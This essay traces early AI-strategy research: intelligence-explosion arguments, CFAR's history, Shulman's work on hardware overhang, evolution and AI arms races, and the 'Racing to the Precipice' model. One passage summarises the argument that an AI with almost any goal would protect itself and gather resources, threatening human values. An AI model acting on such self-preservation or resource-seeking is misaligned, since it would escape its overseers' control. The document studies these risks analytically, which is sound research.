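People have predicted AI badly for decades, which is an obvious objection to the chapter's claim. Kaj Sotala and Stuart Armstrong examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, and *How We're Predicting AI* reports that the experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. These findings are a good reason to distrust a confident date, but they give little reason to dismiss the chapter's claim, because someone who distrusts all such predictions has no grounds for being sure that AI will not arrive this century.

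They next claimed that human-level AI would probably lead to AI far beyond human ability. A program can run on more or faster hardware than a brain. Its owner can copy it with everything it has learned, and it can examine and edit its own code. These advantages would help drive the loop of self-improvement that the British mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

The improvements might not keep coming at the same size, because each one could be harder to find than the last. Suppose every round of self-improvement yields r times the gain of the round before. If r is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − r) times the first, which is double for r = 0.5 and ten times for r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total has no ceiling until the AI reaches a physical limit. The case for an explosion therefore depends heavily on r, which nobody had measured. Salamon and Bostrom's abstract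 began with past cases of radical speed-up, which can show that sudden acceleration is possible but can't be used to estimate r for AI. This objection applies less to copying, since a million copies of a good researcher would change a great deal even if AI systems never became much cleverer than people.

The last claim was that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could bring enormous benefits. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, and that people do not know how to write down human values precisely enough to give them to a machine.

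Robin Hanson replied in the same volume that little of this was specific to AI. He argued that values have always changed from one generation to the next, and that when change accelerates, people come into sharper conflict with their descendants, whether or not those descendants are machines. This makes AI look less exceptional but does not improve the outcome, because by Hanson's reasoning the conflict is worst when change is fastest, and an intelligence explosion would be very fast.

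### From summer camps to CFAR

By the time the preprint appeared, Salamon had been working on rationality training for about a year. Issa Rice and Vipul Naik, in their *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, quote a 2016 *New York Times* article by Jennifer Kahn on how this began. Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out what to do about that.

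Kahn wrote her account five years later, but it fits the record from 2011. On 24 April that year, Salamon advertised a "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk" (existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). The mini-camp ran from 28 May to 4 June, and the longer Rationality Boot Camp ran from mid-June to August.

The founders drew up articles of incorporation on 18 July 2011 for a "Feynman Foundation", which became CFAR. Salamon's co-founders were Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith, who goes by Valentine. Salamon served as executive director and Galef as president.

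On 29 March 2012, two days before the date on Muehlhauser's preprint notice, Salamon announced three more minicamps for May, June and July. This time the title was just "Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness". The institute published the name "Center for Applied Rationality" on 8 May, and the company officially adopted it on 10 July. In August the first Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a free camp for mathematically minded high school students, took place in Berkeley.

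Salamon's move came before the 2013 decision, so the decision cannot have caused it. She had taken on the new task before the institute held its first mathematics workshop, and CFAR's name was public three days before Holden Karnofsky criticised the institute on LessWrong. If anything, her move contributed to the decision, since handing the teaching to CFAR helped to leave the institute with only research.

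Salamon gave up forecasting as her main occupation, but she did not clearly break with the institute. She remained close to MIRI, and her new job came from a problem that her colleagues had run into in their work on AI risk.

### CFAR's return to AI safety

CFAR's main product was a workshop, usually for about 32 people. It held seven workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and only four in 2015. It first taught in Europe in 2014. By July 2017 it counted 909 alumni.

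CFAR's most direct contribution to AI research in those years was the MIRI Summer Fellows programme, which it ran from 7 to 26 July 2015. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, recommended a $111,757 grant to CFAR for a workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students". Rice and Naik could not establish whether the money was for the summer fellows or a separate event.

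The best outside assessment of the summer fellows programme came from Open Philanthropy. When it gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years in July 2016, it wrote that it was unsure about CFAR's management and had seen only limited improvement in the previous two years. It named the programme as a possible exception because it understood that the programme had been fairly successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. The clearest benefit to AI safety that Open Philanthropy could identify was therefore CFAR's help in staffing the mathematical research that MIRI chose in 2013, after Salamon had left forecasting.

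In December 2016 Salamon made AI safety CFAR's stated priority in a LessWrong post, "CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety". Nine days later she published a second post about "the good things folks wanted from 'cause neutrality'". Cause neutrality meant teaching people to think well without steering them towards a particular problem. The second post's title suggests that some supporters were sorry to lose it.

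Part of the neutral work moved elsewhere. On 10 December Salamon said that Galef would start a small spin-off to help people in technology and academia talk through their disagreements, and that it would "not have opinions on AI". Galef stepped down as president at the end of the year, and Salamon replaced her.

Donors as a group kept supporting CFAR after the change. Its 2017 appeal raised $759,829, against a goal of $740,000. One cannot tell from the total whether the people who had valued neutrality kept giving or others interested in AI replaced them.

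In February 2018 CFAR and MIRI held the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshop, for programmers and others with technical skills. They held seven more that year and many in 2019. MIRI described the material as a mixture of rationality training and AI risk, including forecasting, different views of where the technical problems lie, and possible lines of research. The workshops covered both forecasting, Salamon's earlier subject, and the kind of technical work that MIRI now prioritized.

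### Did the training work?

CFAR produced two kinds of evidence about its own effects. One was a longitudinal study that followed participants in workshops held between February 2014 and April 2015 over time. This design can detect whether people change after a workshop. Showing that the workshop caused the change also requires a comparison with similar people who did not attend, since people who sign up for a self-improvement course may already be changing their lives.

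The other was a set of case studies from January 2017, in which CFAR described its influence on MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Arbital, an online discussion platform. These relate more directly to AI safety, but CFAR chose the cases and wrote them up itself. It is also hard to know what the three organisations would have done without CFAR, especially MIRI, which had been working with CFAR's founders since before CFAR existed.

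In January 2018 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a further $1 million over two years. CFAR skipped its fundraiser that year after a controversy over how a committee of its alumni had handled allegations against a member of the community. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave it $150,000 to avoid major cuts over the next few months. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy made an "exit grant" of $375,000, enough to run CFAR for about a year.

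The pandemic stopped the workshops soon afterwards. In June 2020 CFAR announced a sabbatical for its staff to read, study and consider what to do next. By September it was trying out individual coaching. Salamon later published what she called her "low-quality thoughts" on why CFAR had not made more progress on an effective art of rationality.

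## Carl Shulman's strategic research, 2009 to 2013

Carl Shulman kept working on strategy after Salamon left it for rationality training. According to the EA Forum's short biography *Carl Shulman*, he had a philosophy degree from Harvard, had attended law school in New York, and had worked for a law firm and a hedge fund. At the Singularity Institute he wrote about how hard AI would be to build, how suddenly it might improve once it existed, and how competition would affect its safety. He wrote four of his main works from these years with researchers at Oxford.

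### Why late AI could arrive suddenly

In October 2010 Shulman and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, gave a talk in Munich about what would follow if software rather than hardware was holding AI back. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an argument made by several well-known AI researchers. According to this argument, computers more powerful than the brain will be cheap within a few decades, and somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within another twenty years, so human-level AI should exist before 2060.

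Critics usually attacked the step from hardware to software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the talk, Sandberg (2010) conceded that they had a point. Faster computers had clearly helped with chess and computer vision, but in many areas the link between hardware and progress was weak. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He and Shulman suggested that progress in AI was limited by the need for rare ideas, which extra researchers do not produce much sooner. In their example, 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten.

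They then considered how much computing power would be available when the software was ready. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest project can first afford to run one human-level AI in 2040, and that the computing power it can afford doubles every two years. If the software is ready in 2040, the project can run one copy then and 32 by 2050. If the software isn't ready until 2060, the project can immediately run 1,024 copies, or fewer copies at much higher speed. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang".

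So people who are optimistic about software should expect AI early, followed by an intelligence explosion that at first grows only as fast as the hardware. Pessimists should expect AI late, followed by a very sharp explosion. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently predict that AI would arrive late and then improve gradually. Salamon used the same reasoning in her 2011 abstract with Bostrom, noting that if software is the bottleneck, the first AIs may run far faster than human speed.

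Sandberg thought a late breakthrough was the dangerous case. After decades of disappointment, few people would be prepared, there would be little time to make the AI safe, and whoever was first would be tempted to neglect safety. He had no easy remedy. Societies could set up institutions to watch for a late breakthrough, but they have little reason to maintain protections against something that looks unlikely. They could slow the growth of computing power, but he doubted that anyone would want to. They could also push for software copies of human brains, which might arrive while hardware was still scarce. But if the neuroscience was the last part to be solved, brain copies would have a hardware overhang too.

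The argument is somewhat inconsistent. If 10,000 people cannot find the rare ideas much faster than 1,000 can, a thousand copies of an AI researcher may not find them much faster either. Running the copies at high speed would help more, but they would still have to wait for experiments. Shulman and Sandberg also needed to assume that hardware cannot make up for missing ideas. If researchers can use spare computing power to make a clumsy method work, they will get to AI sooner and have less computing power to spare when they do.

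Early AI might also be less gradual than Shulman and Sandberg thought. Training a large neural network takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained the first human-level system could run many copies at once. Better software could then drive progress even if the hardware stayed the same. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates what happens after AI takes over improving AI software, with computing power held constant. It puts the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year at 57%, and of fitting in ten years or more at 18%, though it warns readers not to trust the exact numbers. This is a bigger problem for Shulman and Sandberg's claim about early AI than for their claim about late AI.

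### What evolution can show about the difficulty of AI

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec had argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, human engineers can probably do the same before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined how well the evidence from evolution supports this argument.

One way to use the argument is to propose rerunning evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would require. The world contains about 10¹⁹ insects. Giving each of them the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they added a factor of ten for all other animals. Simulating these 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution, and finishing within a year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second by their estimate, depending on how detailed the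 simulation of each neuron is. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶.

The lower figure, 10³¹ operations per second, looks like a mistake. Shulman and Bostrom's crudest model of a neuron needs about one operation per second, so running 10²⁵ neurons at a billion times natural speed would take 10³⁴. Computing power had been growing tenfold every 6.7 years, and another century at that pace would bring it to about 10³¹, roughly the published lower bound but a thousandth of the corrected one. The correction therefore supports their conclusion that brute force would not be enough even after a century. A programmer could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, which nature never did, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten.

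In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, the slides for a talk, Shulman criticized a version of the argument that doesn't involve simulation. In this version, if a blind process found intelligence, the problem cannot be terribly hard, and people who can plan ahead should be able to solve it. Shulman compared intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, which is good evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would probably live on a planet without it. The existence of intelligence doesn't give us the same kind of evidence, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved, even if that happens on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

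Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and Shulman and Bostrom worked through the two leading proposals. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you should also treat your own existence as a reason to favour theories on which many observers exist.

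They explained the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, heads and tails were equally likely before you looked at the number. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. The chance of heads is therefore 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. Under SIA, tails was a hundred times as likely as heads before you looked, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Your room number exactly cancels this advantage, so the chance of heads is one half.

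The same reasoning applies to planets in place of rooms. If you apply SSA to the group of all evolved intelligent beings, you learn nothing from your existence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because every member of the group comes from a planet where it evolved. Under SIA, if intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like you as there are if it is hard to evolve, so you should favour easy evolution by that factor. Even biological evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would hardly weaken that conclusion.

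SIA thus rescues the evolutionary argument, but it does so almost regardless of the evidence, and it has other consequences that are hard to accept. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like them must become certain of it. SIA may also count against the possibility of powerful AI. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that an AI should be good at crossing space, so the absence of anyone colonising our galaxy is a reason to doubt that such AI is possible. Shulman and Bostrom thought this objection probably loses its force once one considers that we might live in a computer simulation, which SIA also makes more probable.

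### Clever animals and hard steps

Under SSA, the details of natural history matter. Observers must find that intelligence evolved once in their own ancestry, but they aren't guaranteed to find it in other lineages. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, although their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants are also clever, and they split off from our line long before there were apes. So getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

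This evidence leaves two gaps. The worm already had neurons, which evolved only once on Earth and may have been a fluke. No other living species has human-level intelligence, so the last steps toward it might be the hard ones. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out, however, that the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following, as humans have done by driving their closest relatives to extinction.

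The timing of evolution adds something. Call a step "hard" if it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through the period in which Earth can support life. Among planets that produce intelligence at all, the share that do so at least as early is therefore 0.8ⁿ:

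| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 14 | 4% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10 billion |

Shulman and Bostrom, following work by the physicist Brandon Carter and by Robin Hanson, concluded that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps. This limit is fairly loose, since with seven steps about one successful planet in five would do as well as Earth, and the usual 5% standard for statistical evidence would allow as many as 13. But the same reasoning rules out hundreds of hard steps, and makes it unlikely that more than one occurred in the last few million years, after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

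The calculation limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, so a single step could still have been extremely improbable. Which step that was matters a good deal for AI. Shulman noted in his slides that engineers already have computers, so they do not have to invent multicellular life, and that they can dissect animal brains to learn how those brains work. He added that if the hard steps came early, there may be little warning between AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee and human-level AI.

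Shulman and Bostrom judged that the argument from evolution still has strong support under SIA and perhaps moderate support under SSA. Their case is a persuasive answer to anyone who thinks human-level AI may be impossibly hard, but it gives little help in predicting when it will arrive. Even if intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, concluding that engineers will produce it this century requires an assumption about how good engineers are. Shulman and Bostrom said openly that evidence for that assumption has to come from somewhere else.

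### The race to build AI first

Shulman was interested in AI arms races from the start. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) compared controlling advanced AI with controlling nuclear weapons. He and Stuart Armstrong, who then listed his affiliation as a company called InhibOx, returned to the comparison in 2011.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that a lead of a few months could matter far more with AI than with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers first tested weapons in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If an intelligence explosion speeds up all other research, a country that is a year behind may be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm that country safely. An accident during development could threaten everyone, while most of the benefit of being first would go to one country. A treaty would help, but inspectors would have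 to watch scientists and computers throughout each country, and a successful cheater might become too powerful to punish.

They promised a mathematical model, which appeared as an FHI technical report in October 2013. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between n teams with the following quantities:

- **Capability, c**, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
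- **Safety, s**, is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- **Enmity, e**, is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Skill decides the race when μ is large, but a team can easily win by skipping precautions when μ is small.

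Armstrong and colleagues compared three information conditions. With no information, teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. In each case they looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

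The public case with two teams is simple enough to work out in full. Call the gap between the teams' capabilities Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e). To win, it has to overcome the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is then its chance of a safe AI. It will accept defeat if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

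The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is the capability gap and e is the enmity, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. With capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 1, the gap is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70%. If the enmity is 0.5 instead, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%.

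To get the risk before anyone knows the capabilities, one averages over all possible gaps. For two teams, the probability density of a gap Δ is 2(μ − Δ)/μ². If μ is at least as large as e, the risk is

∫₀ᵉ (1 − Δ/e) × 2(μ − Δ)/μ² dΔ = e/μ − e²/(3μ²).

For n = 2, the report's general formula is (μ − e)³/(3eμ²) − μ/(3e) + 1, which gives the same expression when the cube is multiplied out. With e = 1 and μ = 2, it equals 1/2 − 1/12, or about 42%. The next table compares this with the other conditions, using the report's formulas for two teams.

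| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In every row, the outcome is safest when the teams know nothing about capabilities. Each team then has to assume that it has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly would make it slightly more likely to win, but would also add a slight risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. With e = 1 and μ = 2, these effects cancel out at complete safety, so neither team cuts anything.

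A team that knows only its own capability may as well gamble if it is weak, since it can beat only an even weaker rival. Weak teams seldom win, however, so a disaster usually requires both teams to be weak. With public information, two strong teams will also gamble if their capabilities are close. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so public information becomes the most dangerous condition.

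The report's abstract claims more than the mathematics supports. It describes the danger as increasing the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, but in the fourth row of the table, public information is safer than private. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the report. They suggest that teams share more in such cases and keep their knowledge to themselves when capability or enmity is high, but they also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

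Reducing enmity between teams also always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does. With e = 1, μ = 2 and public information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. More teams can be safer when information is private and capability is high, because the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

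How much of this carries over to a real race depends on the assumptions. One of the strongest is that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a rule that leaves room for luck. If kᵢ is a team's score (its capability minus its safety), its chance of beating team j is

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)),

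where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, and 98% of the time if m is 20. They found public information riskier than private information only when m is high. Otherwise it helps, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. The warning about public information therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead is nearly certain to win. Oddly, Shulman and Armstrong had listed random noise in development times as part of their model in 2011. In the 2013 report, the only chance left in the race is in the teams' capabilities.

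Emery-Xu and colleagues also give an example that counts against secrecy. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Better information about Germany's progress would have removed a reason to race.

Readers on LessWrong raised further objections in *A model of AI development*. One complained that the model leaves out reputation, which gives companies a reason to be careful, and cited car makers fitting air bags as an example. Another replied that organisations can also protect their reputations by hiding accidents, as the Soviet Union tried to do after Chernobyl. A third wondered what would happen over several rounds, in which each team's choices would reveal something about what it knew.

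The most serious objection in that discussion came from a reader who doubted that a company would understand which precautions it needed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1 and knows accurately how safe that level is. Real teams will disagree about the danger, and Shulman and Armstrong had written in 2011 that the most optimistic or careless teams were likely to take the lead. A model that included this disagreement would probably show higher risks, because the winner would tend to be a team that had underestimated them.

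When enmity is below 1, the rule s = Δ/e describes only the safest of several equilibria. In the example with a capability gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the follower could take no precautions, and the leader would then have to lower its safety level from 0.6 to 0.3 to stay ahead. The follower loses either way, so it has no reason to change. Careful teams would probably avoid this outcome, but the model alone does not rule it out.

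The zeros in the table are also questionable. They depend on the assumptions that any team can achieve complete safety if it wants to and that teams know nothing about their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to that state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was. No policy could keep researchers that ignorant as the technology got closer. The report is more useful for showing that openness can backfire than for estimating how likely a disaster is.

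### Selecting embryos for intelligence

Shulman's other paper with Bostrom from this period, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), examined whether selecting embryos for intelligence would work, how soon, and how it would affect society. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body and implants one or more of the embryos. If scientists could predict intelligence from DNA, parents could choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence.

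The expected gain in IQ from choosing the best of n embryos follows from a standard formula:

gain = E(n) × 15 × √(v/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ scores, and v is the share of the differences in IQ that the DNA test can predict. The formula halves v because the genes of brothers and sisters vary only about half as much as those of unrelated people. E(n) is the average height of the best of n random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations: 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The results for some illustrative values of v are:

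| Share of IQ differences predicted | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 points | 5.2 points | 8.4 points |
| 33% | 3.4 points | 9.4 points | 15.3 points |
| 50% | 4.2 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

Each additional embryo helps less. Going from two to ten adds slightly more than going from ten to a hundred, although producing a hundred costs far more. Later estimates fall within the same range. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that extends Shulman and Bostrom's work, gives an upper bound of 9 points for the best of ten. A more sceptical article, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts it at about 6 points, even with the best predictor current methods could produce.

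Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. According to the full abstract, which a LessWrong user posted in *[link] Shulman & Bostrom*, the effects could be very large if selection were combined with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. This is the iterated embryo selection that The Uncertain Future had allowed for. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos, at 9.4 points each, would add 47 points, but the real gain would be lower because selection gradually reduces genetic variation. The EA Forum biography credits Shulman with the idea of iterated selection.

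As in The Uncertain Future, the connection with AI is that smarter researchers could develop it sooner. They would also speed up work on making AI safe, and they might be better at seeing the danger, so it isn't obvious whether someone worried about AI risk should welcome them.

The effect also depends on AI arriving late enough. A child whose parents chose the embryo in February 2014, when the paper appeared, would turn 20 near the end of 2034. The paper therefore matters to strategy mainly for people who expect AI to take several more decades.

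### Oxford co-authors and unpublished drafts

Shulman began writing papers with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) before he went to work there. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists eight papers from 2009 and 2010. Shulman wrote three of them alone, and only one has a co-author from FHI, Sandberg. The next three papers on the list, about evolution, embryos and AI races, are all with Bostrom, who was also at FHI.

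Shulman did this work while the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, was paying him. *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the LessWrong announcement of the evolution paper, describes him as a research fellow of the institute and Bostrom as a professor at FHI. When MIRI (2013) announced a preprint of the embryo paper on 30 October, it said Shulman had co-written it "during his time as a MIRI research fellow". It used the same phrase for the race report four weeks later, in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). However, the title page of the published embryo paper lists both men at FHI. The race report took longer than the embryo paper to appear in a journal; *AI & Society* published it online in July 2015.

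Shulman's published papers are only part of his work. Rice quotes a description of "a giant folder of hundreds of blog post drafts" that Shulman kept for ideas, citations and links. Some finished or nearly finished work is also hard to find. Rice lists "Will the future be good?", a paper with Nick Beckstead of Oxford, as unpublished. In December 2012 Shulman gave a talk on whether people could use untrustworthy software copies of human brains to make trustworthy ones. Bostrom later cited the talk as a paper, but Rice could find only a video.

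This fits Muehlhauser's complaint to Wei Dai that MIRI's best strategic thinking had not been written down. But Shulman did blog regularly. Rice lists more than a dozen of his posts from 2012 and about as many from 2013, on subjects such as immigration, farm animals and where to give money. Judging by their titles, hardly any are about AI.

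## Carl Shulman's move to Oxford and to advising donors

Carl Shulman left MIRI at the end of August 2013. MIRI had announced in April that he would spend nearly all of that year on strategy, so he left with four months of the plan remaining. MIRI gave the date in a footnote to its blog post *Effective Altruism and Flow-Through Effects* (14 September 2013), explaining that he had left "to study computer science".

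That explanation is MIRI's, and Shulman is not known to have confirmed it or said where he meant to study. The EA Forum biography, last edited in February 2021, mentions his philosophy degree and time at law school but not computer science. He may not have finished a degree in it, or the biography may be incomplete.

Other documents are consistent with the date. He was still a MIRI research fellow on 19 August, when he joined a recorded telephone conversation about charity. On 25 September GiveWell listed him as a research associate of FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. By 30 October MIRI was writing about his fellowship in the past tense.

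The date he became an associate of FHI is less certain. An unsigned profile on the AI Prophecy Index, a website about AI thinkers, dates the affiliation from 2012 to 2024 but gives no evidence. If those dates are right, he held both positions for about a year, which would not have been unusual. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* is meant to list every research fellow, but it includes other arrivals in 2012 and 2013 and not his.

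A research associate was probably not an employee. In September 2013 FHI had the equivalent of 12 full-time staff "plus research associates", according to GiveWell's notes. FHI could still have paid Shulman for some work, but these documents don't show whether it did. They also don't show that he was ever in Oxford, so his move there may have been only a change of affiliation.

### Daniel Dewey, and MIRI's help with *Superintelligence*

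Daniel Dewey also went to FHI, but he was a technical researcher. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Dewey's known tie to the Singularity Institute is through his papers. In April 2013, when he was already in Oxford, MIRI cited two of them, from 2011 and 2012, as examples of Friendly AI mathematics.

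Dewey therefore joined FHI before MIRI announced its new priorities, and worked on the subject MIRI was about to favour. In September 2014 he was still raising money for FHI on LessWrong. He later became a program officer at Open Philanthropy, working on risks from advanced AI.

MIRI kept working with FHI after Shulman left, most visibly on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had started a general book about existential risks in 2009. Sandberg writes that the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a long research project and then a separate book. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, and a study group in Oxford discussed the work as it developed.

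MIRI spent more than 100 hours in 2013 commenting on drafts, and another 15 or more on early drafts of Robin Hanson's book about software copies of human brains. By MIRI's own estimates, an in-depth blog post took between 10 and 60 hours, so 100 hours might have produced roughly two to ten posts. MIRI did not name the commenters, but Shulman worked there for eight months of that year, so some of the hours may be his.

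For 2014, MIRI planned to help promote the book and publish a reading guide so that more people would finish it. It also wanted to publish short descriptions of strategy projects that students could take on, but expected to wait until the book was out. The two institutes also cooperated in other ways. FHI hosted a week-long MIRI mathematics workshop in November 2013 and another MIRI-linked workshop the following July. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI published *Smarter Than Us* in February 2014. The book is a short introduction to AI risk by Armstrong, who worked at FHI.

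### Advice before and after he left

Shulman had been advising people on how to do good since his first months on the Singularity Institute's staff. From November 2011 to February 2012 he wrote for 80,000 Hours, a charity that helps people choose careers, and in early 2012 he was its director of careers research. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists six of his posts there, including one on the odds of becoming Britain's prime minister and one that compares starting a company to poker.

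In their August 2013 telephone conversation about giving, *Flow through effects conversation*, Karnofsky, Shulman and colleagues (2013) discussed the indirect and long-run results of good deeds. For example, a net that protects a child from malaria may also help the child grow up healthier, earn more and support a family, and some of these effects may outlast everyone involved. The other participants were Nick Beckstead of FHI, Paul Christiano, and Rob Wiblin of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

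According to MIRI's summary, all five seemed to agree that more research on such effects would be very valuable, but they saw a risk that nobody could make much progress. GiveWell chose to work on easier problems for the time being, and Wiblin said he might organise research to find out how hard progress would be. These effects mattered to MIRI because it expected to do good only indirectly, by influencing how people eventually build advanced AI.

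Shulman kept blogging after he left MIRI. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists 22 posts from September 2013 to early September 2014, again hardly any of them about AI. One is "A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy", which he and Beckstead published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 5 November 2013. Beckstead had joined FHI that June after writing a philosophy dissertation on the importance of shaping the far future.

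Another post, from that December, discusses a puzzle for anyone who gives alongside a much richer donor. Suppose a charity can use $1 million and a foundation intends to cover whatever is missing. Someone who gives the charity $1,000 does not raise its budget, because the foundation pays $1,000 less.

Shulman considered Good Ventures, a foundation that worked closely with GiveWell and was investing most of its money until it had better information about where to give. He therefore suggested that donating in its place was another way of saving for future donations. How this compares with saving the money yourself depends partly on whether you expect to agree with the foundation's later choices.

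### What he told GiveWell about catastrophes

Less than a month after Shulman left MIRI, Alexander Berger and Sean Conley of GiveWell interviewed him about global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war, and about existential risks. GiveWell wrote up the conversation in its own words.

According to GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), Shulman began by separating recoverable catastrophes from extinction. Most global catastrophes are far more likely to do terrible damage than to end civilisation. If humanity recovers, one can estimate the deaths and economic damage and compare prevention with other charity, such as buying bed nets. Extinction also prevents all later generations from existing, so its importance depends mainly on how much future people count.

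Philosophers such as Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought that future people count for a great deal, and so a premature end to history would be very bad. Others saw nothing bad in preventing people from coming into existence. Shulman observed that hardly anyone applies the first view consistently. People invoke future generations to justify spending on climate change or pensions, but not across all policy. The economist William Nordhaus took this inconsistency as a reason against the view. He argued that if future people counted so heavily, the living would also have to save and invest at rates they would never accept.

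Shulman then argued that reducing a risk today is worth much more if later risks will fall. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, had assumed a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year. On that assumption, civilisation would last 1,000 years on average, and its chance of surviving a million years would be about 1 in 10⁴³⁴.

The table compares this with an illustrative case in which the risk also starts at 0.1% a year but halves every century. The total risk over all future time is then 0.001 × 100/ln 2, or 0.144, so the chance of never going extinct is e^(−0.144), or 87%. The last row counts only the first million years.

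| | Risk stays at 0.1% a year | Risk halves every century |
|---|---|---|
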